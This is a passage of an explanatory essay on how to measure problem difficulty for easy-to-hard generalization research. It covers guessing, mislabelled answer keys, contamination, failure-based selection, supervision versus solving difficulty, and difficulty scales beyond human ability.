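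If a model guesses at random on the multiple-choice questions it cannot solve, a 60-point fall in the share it can solve lowers its accuracy by only 45 points with four options and 30 points with two. This distorts comparisons between datasets most, because chance accuracy is 25% on ARC and MMLU and close to 0% on GSM8K.

SGR is less vulnerable to guessing. If the model guesses in the same way under all three training conditions, guessing shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. But a true gain of 20 points is measured as 15 with four answer options and 10 with two. The denominator shrinks while most of the noise remains, which makes SGR less precise.

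Researchers can correct for guessing by subtracting chance accuracy from the score and dividing by one minus chance accuracy. A score of 40% on four-option questions then becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. This correction assumes that models guess at random, as do simple guessing parameters in item response theory (IRT). But Land and Bikel point out that accuracy can fall below chance when a wrong option attracts models. Asking for a written answer without giving options avoids this problem.

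### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key makes a question look hard on every measure that relies on the key. A model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, its loss on the key's answer is high, and further training makes little difference.

Even GSM8K has such errors. *KisMATH* (2025) looked at 1,000 of its test problems and found 11 wrong answers and nine ambiguous questions. It checked only the problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the answer key, so it could have missed others. Kordi and colleagues manually checked the hardest tenth of GSM8K and found wrong labels on almost 4% of the problems, compared with 1.1% in a random sample. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabelled part of MMLU by hand, found errors in a non-negligible share of the questions, and reported that correcting them automatically is difficult even when the type of each error is known.

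Error rates are much higher on the hardest tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ansari and colleagues audited only questions that a strong model had always failed, but their audit implies an error rate of at least 43% across their whole set, even if all the questions they did not audit were sound. The two teams probably applied different standards.

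Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much the share of wrong labels rises when one keeps only the items that models fail. The test used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard test for image classifiers that people have since relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Only 11% of these universal failures were what one would want in a hard set, namely correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there. The general rule is

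$$\text{error rate in the hard set} = \text{overall error rate} \times \frac{\text{share of wrong labels that end up in the hard set}}{\text{share of all items that end up in the hard set}}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions (5%) have wrong answer keys, and 48 of those 50 rank among the 100 hardest. The error rate is then 48% in the hardest tenth and about 0.2% in the other 900 questions.

What this does to SGR depends on whether the errors are in the test set or the training set. In the following example, no model ever gives the wrong answer in a faulty key, and wrong keys in the training set halve the benefit of hard training:

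| Hard items | No training | Easy training | Hard training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keys correct | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 48% of test keys wrong | 26% | 31% | 36% | 50% |
| 48% of test and training keys wrong | 26% | 31% | 31% | 100% |

Labeling errors in the test set lower all three accuracies in proportion, which leaves SGR unchanged but less precise. Labeling errors in the training data make easy data look better, because hard data tends to have worse labels. That may be a real advantage of easy data in practice, but it isn't evidence that what a model learns from easy problems carries over to hard ones.

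Of the items that Land and Bikel's IRT method flagged as suspicious, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Some of the errors had been copied into newer datasets from older ones, including GSM8K. Experts should still review the items such a method flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) took a set of statistics exams and checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, and the rest were truly difficult, needed an image or referred to another question.

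Repairing or removing faulty items can change scores a lot. Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on Humanity's Last Exam before and after repairing it, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the items that had been faulty. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average rise of about 13 points on one benchmark after flagged tasks were removed. However, an audit that examines only failures is biased, because it can find correct answers that were marked wrong but not wrong answers that were marked correct. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed on some elementary word problems, so bad labels hadn't caused all of their mistakes.

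### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, makes hard questions look easy if the model has memorised their answers. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because all the leading models it tried could reproduce original, human-written bug fixes (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Hase and colleagues similarly suspect that Qwen-72B was trained on StrategyQA questions with written-out reasoning.

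Memorisation can make easy data look better than it is, because training on any examples may be enough to get the model to recall what it has memorised. Suppose this recall adds 10 points on hard questions, whether the model trains on easy or hard data. If easy training also brings 2 points of real improvement and hard training brings 8, SGR is 12/18, or 67%. On questions the model had never seen, it would be 2/8, or 25%.

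Hase and colleagues recommend test questions that are private or newer than the model's training data. Another option is to vary old questions, as *GSM-Plus* (2024) did with GSM8K. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93% to 86%, while people's accuracy on a sample of the same problems rose slightly, from 97% to 99%. The variations weren't harder for people, so memorisation may explain some of GPT-4's decline, although a change of wording can also lower a model's accuracy.

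Wrong answer keys can help show whether a model has seen a benchmark's labels, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong label by solving the problem correctly. Land and Bikel found one reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The model had probably either seen those labels or been tuned too closely to that kind of benchmark.

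### Selection by failure

Some hard sets consist of questions that particular models got wrong. ARC's Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both of the simple programs described earlier got wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) considered a question only if leading models of the time failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than guessing. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

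This kind of selection is unfair to the models used as filters. It concentrates on their particular weaknesses, and it also counts their bad luck against them. Suppose a model tries 1,000 questions once, and researchers keep the ones it fails:

| Model's true success rate | Questions | Failed on the first attempt | Of those, solved on a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 48 |
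| 80% | 200 | 40 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 80 |

The model's score on the 780 questions is 0% by construction, but on a second attempt it scores 80/780, or 10%, without having improved. This is regression to the mean. The model failed some of these questions by chance the first time, and it gets some of them right on the second attempt. Another model with the same success rate on each question would score 10% on its first attempt and look better than the model used to filter the questions. A model with the same overall ability but unrelated strengths would score 22%.

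For example, Clark and colleagues' search program scored 1% on the Challenge Set's test questions and 74% on the Easy Set's. When they gave it a different collection of text to search, its score rose to 20% on the Challenge Set and fell to 63% on the Easy Set. Its accuracy over both sets together went from 50% to 49%, so the program had become slightly worse overall despite improving by 19 points on the Challenge Set.

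On Humanity's Last Exam, the first models tested scored between 3% and 13%. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. Later gains are far too large to be explained by randomness. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

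Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested 18 language models as filters. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the items these classifiers usually got right. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter, and none rose. The models are old, but this bias against the filter model doesn't depend on their age. Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators disagreed, so selecting items that models get wrong also adds label noise. Having people check the remaining items can remove some of this noise. People checked ImageNet-A, a set of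 photographs that a classifier got wrong, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

If an easy-to-hard study uses the same attempts to select the hard set and to measure the zero-shot baseline, the baseline will be too low. In the example above, it would be 0%. Easy training that taught the model nothing would appear to raise accuracy to 10%, and if hard training raised it to 20%, SGR would be 50% when the true value is zero. Researchers can avoid this by using separate attempts. With 16 attempts per question, they can use eight to decide which questions are hard and the other eight to measure the baseline. If they filter with a different model, they should leave that model out of any comparison between models on the filtered set.

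## Is a problem that is hard to solve also hard to supervise?

Most of the measures discussed so far, from contest results to human completion time, describe how hard an item is to solve. But easy-to-hard training is meant for items with high supervision difficulty, meaning it is hard to tell whether a given answer is right.

### Four combinations

A problem that is hard to solve can be easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes a single multiplication. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, while a checker only has to confirm that the original clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Research is often the other way round. A scientist can suggest an experiment in minutes, and colleagues may argue for weeks about whether it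 would be useful.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to solve** | Primary-school arithmetic | Proposing a plausible experiment |
| **Hard to solve** | Sudoku, factoring large numbers | Establishing that a new AI model is safe |

A problem with only one right answer can't be much harder to check than to solve, because a checker can solve it and compare answers. This doesn't work for open-ended tasks. For example, a researcher who has designed a good experiment still has to work out whether somebody else's design is better. Proposing an experiment is "easy" only in the sense that a plausible proposal is easy to produce.

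Even within one dataset, the difficulty of checking can depend on the answer. In a 3-SAT problem, a checker can quickly test a proposed set of true and false values against every clause. If the answer is that no set of values satisfies every clause, there is usually no comparably short check.

The difference between hard to solve and hard to supervise matters when researchers split a dataset into easy and hard problems. Primary-school sums are easy by either definition. Sudokus are hard if difficulty means failure rate or human time, but people can supervise them directly because solutions are easy to check. A developer can let a model attempt a puzzle many times and reward the correct solutions, without relying on transfer from easier puzzles. Conversely, if researchers sort problems by the time needed to write an answer, experiment proposals end up in the easy training set even though their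 labels are unreliable. Studies of easy-to-hard generalization are meant to address problems that are hard both to solve and to check, but they can test on these problems only if someone has put unusual effort into establishing the answers.

Test sets therefore probably contain too many hard problems that are easy to check, because their labels are easier to verify. Suppose hard training adds 10 points on hard problems, whether or not they are easy to check, while easy training adds 9 points on those that are easy to check and 3 on those that aren't. SGR is then 90% on the first kind and 30% on the second. A study that tests mostly on the first kind would report an SGR near 90%, although the SGR that matters for supervision is the 30% on problems that are hard to check.

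### Measuring how hard an answer is to judge

The most direct measure is annotator error. Researchers show people proposed answers, ask whether each is right and compare their judgments with a trusted key. The two possible errors, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, need separate rates. If a share *r* of the proposed answers are right, and annotators accept right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, then

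$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}$$

Problems that are hard to solve can produce bad labels even when they are no harder to judge. Suppose annotators accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, on both easy and hard problems. If a model gets 80% of easy problems right, 92% of the answers they accept are right. If it gets 10% of hard problems right, only 25% of the answers they accept are right.

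Annotator error also depends on which wrong answers people see. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give a good example from philosophy. An argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline;
- all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true;
- therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

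One critique of the argument is that its first premise already contains an "ought". Three human experts scored the critique's strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored it at 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise hides a moral claim. The first critique sounds right, which makes it much harder to reject than an obviously irrelevant one would have been.

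Another measure is how long checking takes. In the same dataset, rating a critique of a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes on average. At 10 minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would take more than 240 hours. Checking time has the same weakness as human completion time, because someone who misses an error may finish quickly. Studies should therefore time only correct judgments, which again requires a trusted answer key.

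Disagreement between annotators can be measured without an answer key, but it doesn't distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones. Suppose two people each have a 70% chance of judging a difficult yes/no question correctly. If their errors are independent, they disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the time. The rate is the same for a question with two defensible readings if each person has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular one. More time or expertise could help with the difficult question, but the ambiguous one needs rewriting. Agreement doesn't prove that a question is easy, because people can share a misconception.

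Researchers can also compare experts with skilled non-experts. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with full web access. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and the usual correction for this lowers the experts' score to about 53% and the non-experts' to about 12%.

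The 31-point gap shows that web access and general ability are a poor substitute for training in the field. But GPQA measured how well people answer questions, not how well they judge an answer that comes with an explanation. An explanation might help a non-expert judge the answer, or mislead them if it is persuasive but wrong. The widely used Diamond subset also favours questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, so selection accounts for part of the gap on that subset.

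### Grading has its own difficulty

If people and models found the same answers hard to judge, researchers could use models to estimate supervision difficulty cheaply. Three studies from 2026 give different impressions of whether this would work.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers to the same ten questions. It found no sign that models agreed more with human graders on questions where the graders agreed more with each other. Some of the questions that were easiest for people to grade were among the hardest for models. One possible reason is children's spelling. A teacher can usually work out a word that a child has spelled by ear, but a model may split it into unfamiliar tokens.

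The result is weaker than the number 890 makes it look, because only ten questions differ in how hard they are for people to grade. With ten points, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that models' labels closely matched people's. Three PhD students and 13 models used the same instructions to label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, in classification tasks such as deciding whether a text is about taxes. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, models matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

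Some of that drop would occur even with perfect models, because nobody can reliably predict one person's label on a text that divides people. The disagreement among the models is better evidence. Two different models disagreed about 8% of the time when the students were unanimous and about 27% of the time when the students were split.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether ambiguity was responsible. For one task, they wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, but two weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of this task's apparent difficulty therefore came from the instructions.

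The two studies need not conflict, because Hardy compared whole questions, while the clearest evidence from Nakamura and colleagues concerns texts within a task. Suppose 10% of the answers to question A are borderline, and models grade 75% of the clear answers and 55% of the borderline ones correctly, or 73% overall. On question B, 30% of the answers are borderline, but the writing is easier for models to read, so they grade 95% of the clear answers and 65% of the borderline ones correctly, or 86% overall. People disagree more on question B, yet models grade it more accurately. Within each question, the borderline answers are still the hardest for both people and models.

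The material also differs. Agreement among people on Nakamura and colleagues' tasks ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance. That range makes a relationship across tasks easier to detect, and they did find one. They used mostly recent models and texts such as political speeches rather than children's writing.

Some kinds of judgment are harder for models than for people, and others are easier. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 small open models on 1,600 summaries of news articles. Each rater scored four aspects of every summary. The researchers used an extended Rasch model to predict each score from the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the aspect. They counted a judgment as hard for a group, either the people or the models, if the group's scores were further from these predictions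 than the group's median distance.

| Aspect | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (does the article support the summary's claims?) | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence (is the summary well organised?) | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Checking claims against an article is relatively tedious but clear for a person, while judging coherence leaves more room for different standards. Across all 6,400 judgments, the rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was only 0.09. Noise must explain part of this low correlation, since each human value comes from just eight scores. The differences between aspects are more reliable because each percentage covers 1,600 judgments. The results for consistency were also similar when Cong and colleagues used only expert raters and the larger models.

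However, this measure reflects only how inconsistent the scores are, so a judgment could look easy even if all 17 models missed the same false claim. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models. For now, disagreement among models looks useful for finding ambiguous items, but not a good replacement for testing whether people can judge an answer.

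### Tasks that call for judgment

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks whose results a program can check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but doing much worse when a task requires strategic judgment. Training may make tasks that are hard to supervise harder for models to solve, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and models therefore get less useful practice on those tasks.

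The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment about AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The article also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements may refer to different models or standards. In either case, experts assign the scores using their own judgment rather than a test that a program can run.

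In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used the dataset by Cooper and colleagues in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Cooper rated 946 of that dataset's 951 critiques, while the next most active rater rated 211. A model's score on it therefore depends heavily on one expert's judgment, although the raters discussed their largest disagreements and sometimes revised their scores.

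*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how much work it takes to get usable labels for research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced AI safety researchers scored them. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement was 68% among judgments made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

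The final benchmark contains 92 pairs whose scores differ by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. The discussions probably improved some labels, but the filters removed many of the hardest comparisons. Even on this easier selection, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels only 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given the error margin of about 10 points.

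Hindsight can sometimes provide more reliable labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers had the finished papers, so they knew more than someone judging the idea in advance. Their scores are still opinions, but an easy-to-hard study could use this information gap to test models on proposals that are hard to judge beforehand.

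"Research judgment" also covers several skills. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to choose better questions. A study that treats all research proposals as equally hard to judge could miss this difference.

### When a computer can check the answer

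Writing a formal proof is the extreme case of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. Mathematicians write the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from the rules. Finding the proof may take years, but the program can reject an invalid step even if it looks convincing to a person.

The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1), and both terms are odd. The program would correctly accept the proof, even though it proves nothing about actual primes. Someone has to read the definitions to notice the mistake.

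For advanced theorems, the reader who checks the definitions may have to be an expert. If a theorem is about quantum physics, for example, a proof checker can verify the derivation but not whether the definitions match the physical theory.

How hard a formal theorem is to supervise therefore depends mainly on its statement and definitions, not on the length of its proof. A student may be able to check a statement about whole numbers in minutes even if the proof runs to thousands of pages, while a statement about quantum fields with a short proof may need a specialist. An easy-to-hard study of formal mathematics could sort theorems by the expertise needed to check their statements, which would probably produce a very different easy set from sorting by proof length.

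## How can difficulty be defined beyond human ability?

A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found, so people can sometimes supervise problems they can't solve. But contest results and completion times can't measure how hard those problems are, because both measures stop at a human ceiling, the hardest problem that a specified group of people can solve with specified time and tools.

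### Whose ceiling?

The limit of human ability could mean what one typical person can do, what the best person can do, or what all the world's experts could do given years to work. A problem can be above one of these limits and below another. Hardly anyone can multiply two 50-digit numbers mentally, but most adults could do it with paper and an afternoon to work.

*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, November 2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, shows how far apart the ceilings can be. Each puzzle gives three clues that point to one word. In one puzzle, the clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink like eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer. Two native speakers each attempted all 200 puzzles, and seven others divided them among themselves, so every puzzle got three human answers.

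| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One person | 49.5% |
| Another person | 61.0% |
| Seven people, each doing a part | 51.5% |
| At least one of the three human answers | 78.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 88.8% |

The better of the two individuals missed 35 puzzles that someone else solved, so those puzzles were beyond that person's ability but within the group's. All three human answers were wrong on 43 puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of these.

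Three failures are weak evidence that a puzzle is beyond people in general. If every Dutch speaker has a 30% chance of solving it, all three will fail 34% of the time. The higher-scoring person also left 47 puzzles blank, so more time might have raised the score. Showing that a problem is beyond all experts requires many serious attempts, and usually only well-known open problems have had that many.

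There are at least five ways to extend a scale of difficulty beyond human ability. A useful extension should be able to rank two problems that nobody has solved, and it should be possible for evidence to count against that ranking.

### Estimated years of expert work

The obvious extension is to measure human time in expert-years instead of hours, but timing people becomes impractical before tasks get that long, as METR found with long software tasks. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post about this problem, predicts that the difficulty of building and timing tasks will grow exponentially with their length.

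Experts can still estimate the time for any two problems, including unsolved ones, so this scale always gives a ranking, but the ranking may be unreliable. If estimates for multi-year problems were as accurate as METR found for much shorter tasks, where 80% fell within a factor of four, experts would put a 10-expert-year problem and a 20-expert-year problem in the wrong order about a third of the time. The true error is probably larger, because an unsolved problem may need an idea that nobody has had, which makes past work a poor guide to how long it will take.

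A single estimate of how long experts would need to solve an open problem is almost impossible to refute. If a problem rated at 100 expert-years is solved after two, the estimate may have been bad or the solver lucky. With a hundred rated problems, one could check whether those with lower estimates tend to be solved first. But once a model's solution is published, no expert will spend years finding one independently. Evidence about how long people would have needed will therefore become scarcer as AI solves open problems faster.

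### A scale extended by models

Item response theory (IRT) can place new items on an existing scale if some solvers have attempted both the new items and items already on the scale. These solvers could be models that attempt both problems people can solve and problems people can't.

Suppose the most able person has an ability of 3 on a Rasch scale fitted to people's results. A model that solves 88% of the items of difficulty 3 has an ability of 5. If it solves a new problem in 27% of its attempts, that problem has a difficulty of 6. A stronger model that solves the same problem 73% of the time has an ability of 7, and researchers can use it to place even harder problems on the scale. Errors build up along this chain, so if each link adds an independent standard error of 0.3 units, four links give a total standard error of 0.6.

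Researchers can test this scale's predictions about people only just above the ceiling. A person of ability 3 should solve about one in 20 problems of difficulty 6, so a few hundred attempts would be a fair test. At difficulty 10, the predicted rate is one success in about 1,100 attempts, which is too low to check against human results in practice.

The Dutch puzzles allow a rough check near the ceiling. If difficulty meant the same thing for people and models, the gap between the puzzles that all three human answers got right and those that all three missed should be equally wide for every model. Converting the accuracies that van Noord and Voors report into Rasch units gives:

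| Model | Solved when all three people succeeded | Solved when all three failed | Gap in Rasch units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 95.3% | 72.5% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 31.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 31.8% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.8% | 21.3% | 1.5 |

The three OpenAI models agree remarkably well, considering how much they differ in ability. Google's Gemma fits less well, and models from one company may have similar strengths. (The conversion is also approximate, because each percentage averages over puzzles of different difficulty.)

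As a difficulty scale extends further beyond human ability, "harder" may gradually come to mean "harder for the models tested", because human results determine the lower part of the scale but only models' results determine the upper part. Evidence of this would be difficulty rankings from two families of models that match on problems people can solve but differ on the rest.

The method also needs answers that somebody can check. Van Noord and Voors had them because they built each puzzle from its answer. If researchers instead accept the answer most models give, a mistake that strong models share will make a problem look easy. The method also can't rank problems that no person or model has solved, since they all tie for hardest.

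### Problems of adjustable size

Some families of problems can be made arbitrarily large while their answers stay easy to check. Factoring is the best-studied example. RSA encryption is secure only if it is hard to split a large number into its two secret prime factors, and in 1991 the company behind it began publishing such numbers as a public challenge. The number in each name is its length, which is in decimal digits for some (RSA-260) and in bits for others (RSA-896).

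Three of these numbers have set public records since the start of 2020: RSA-250, RSA-260 and RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the challenge, gave this picture on 1 December 2026. The last column uses a standard formula for the work involved:

| Number | Bits | Status | Estimated work (RSA-896 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | Factored in February 2020 | 0.15 |
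| RSA-260 | 862 | Factored in September 2026 | 0.4 |
| RSA-270 | 895 | Factored in November 2026 | About 1 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | Factored in September 2026 | 1 |
| RSA-280 | 928 | Open | 2.4 |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | Open | 30 |
| RSA-1536 | 1,536 | Open | 3 million |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | Open | 35 billion |

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 and RSA-270. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two 135-digit factors of RSA-896, found with Claude on 19 September. Anyone can multiply them to check. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), this record came from coordinating computing capacity, not a new algorithm.

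The formula describes the general number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers of this kind on ordinary computers. For a number *N*, the work is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

The formula can rank RSA-280 and RSA-1024 although nobody has factored either, and actual computations can test it. It predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The reported computing times were about 30 and 13.5 GPU-years (years of work for one graphics processor), a ratio of 2.2, which is good agreement given that the hardware and software may have differed. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* quotes an expert who expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much work as RSA-250. The formula also gives 2.6 for that pair.

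The order of difficulty is more certain than the size of the gaps. *New RSA number factored* estimates that a 2,048-bit number takes about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as RSA-260, while the figures in the table imply a ratio nine times as large. A better method could change the gaps far more. On a large quantum computer, a simple version of Shor's algorithm would need a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of bits. RSA-2048 would still be harder to factor than RSA-896, but by a factor of about 12 instead of 35 billion.

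The cost of solving a problem can also fall while its size stays fixed. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys. Newsroom America found no evidence for rumours in late November that an AI company had a much faster factoring method.

Even with one method, size ranks only typical members of a family. A method due to Pierre de Fermat, which looks for a square slightly above the number, splits the earlier example of 8,051 at once:

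$$90^2 - 8{,}051 = 49 = 7^2, \qquad 8{,}051 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97$$

This works quickly because 83 and 97 are close together. A 2,048-bit number would be just as easy to factor if its two prime factors were close enough, so the ranking assumes primes chosen at random.

The main limitation of such problem families is that a model can solve harder problems without showing that it can find ideas people lack. No one has factored RSA-1024, but the known method would probably work if somebody paid for the computing. A model could learn to factor larger numbers by running the same program for longer.

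### The least computation that finds an answer

Computer scientists have tried to define difficulty without reference to people, current models or a particular family of problems. The general idea is to measure it by how much computation the best possible solver would need.

Leonid Levin's Kt complexity combines the length of a program with its running time. For an answer *x*,

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\left[\text{length}(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p)\right]$$

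where *p* ranges over all programs that output *x*, length is in bits and time is in steps. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 1,000 + 20, or 1,020. Time enters through its logarithm because of how a blind search works. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, and running each of them for a million (about 2²⁰) steps takes 2¹⁰²⁰ steps in total.

Kt can give a hard question a low score because a program can simply store the answer. The answer to a yes/no question is a single bit, and a program that prints it is short and fast, however long people have argued about the question. Each factor of RSA-896 takes 448 bits to write down, so a program that contains one of them scores under 500. The number field sieve needs about 2⁸² steps, which adds only 82 to its score, but the program itself is probably many thousands of bits long. The lowest-scoring known way to produce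 a factor is therefore a program that already contains it, which nobody could write before finding the factor.

One remedy is to exclude known methods from the measure. If a solver already knows the sieve, only the 82 counts. But difficulty then depends on what the solver knows, which the definition was meant to avoid.

Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* describes the instance complexity of a yes/no item as the length of the shortest program that answers that item correctly and never answers any other item wrongly, although it may output "don't know" for the others. This rules out a program that always prints "yes". A program can still store the answer to one item, by containing a description of that item with its answer and outputting "don't know" for everything else.

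For some hard problems, an even shorter program is enough. For a 3-SAT problem with 75 variables that has a solution, a program can store one solution in 75 bits and test it on any 3-SAT problem it receives, answering "yes" if it satisfies every clause and "don't know" otherwise. This program never makes a mistake. *Certificate-Sensitive Subset Sum* (2025) states the general result that, for programs with a time limit, the instance complexity of an item whose answer is "yes" is at most the length of the shortest evidence that proves it.

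Instance complexity needs a time limit to be a useful measure of difficulty. Without one, a single slow program that tries every possibility can answer all 3-SAT problems, so no 3-SAT problem, however large, has an instance complexity above a fixed constant. The difficulty of a whole class is also a poor guide to the difficulty of its members. Kummer constructed a class of questions that no program can decide in full, yet every question in it has an instance complexity far below what storing the question would require.

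*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) avoids stored answers by defining difficulty for tasks that have many instances, such as adding any two numbers in a range. A task's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy, which is a way of doing the task that is good enough by a stated tolerance. The steps include trying out policies and verifying them. If a search tries 1,000 policies on 20 instances each, and every trial takes 500 steps, it uses 10 million steps, for a difficulty of about 23 in base 2. The calculation uses no results from people or animals. For example, researchers have tested a dolphin on choosing the panel with fewer dots, but the difficulty of that task could be computed without the dolphin's results.

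A single instance is easy or hard only relative to a task. For example, 30 + 0 is an easy case of addition. If the only task is to prove one particular theorem, a solver can store the proof, but memorising answers does not help with a large random set of instances. Famous conjectures are hard to rank by difficulty because each is a single instance and it is unclear which task it belongs to.

Another weakness of all these quantities is that researchers can mostly bound them from only one side. Any program that solves a problem gives an upper limit on its difficulty, but a lower limit requires ruling out every program that would give a lower value. *Statistical mechanics of classical and quantum computational complexity* (2010) notes that one can rarely prove that no efficient algorithm exists. For pure program length, Kummer explains that estimates only fall as one searches for longer, and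 that no general method can determine when they have reached the true value. Kt is computable in principle, since one can try every program up to a given combination of length and running time, but the search soon becomes infeasible.

Upper limits also keep falling. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that an AI system improved the best proven limit for factoring, set in 1992, without creating a practical threat to encryption.

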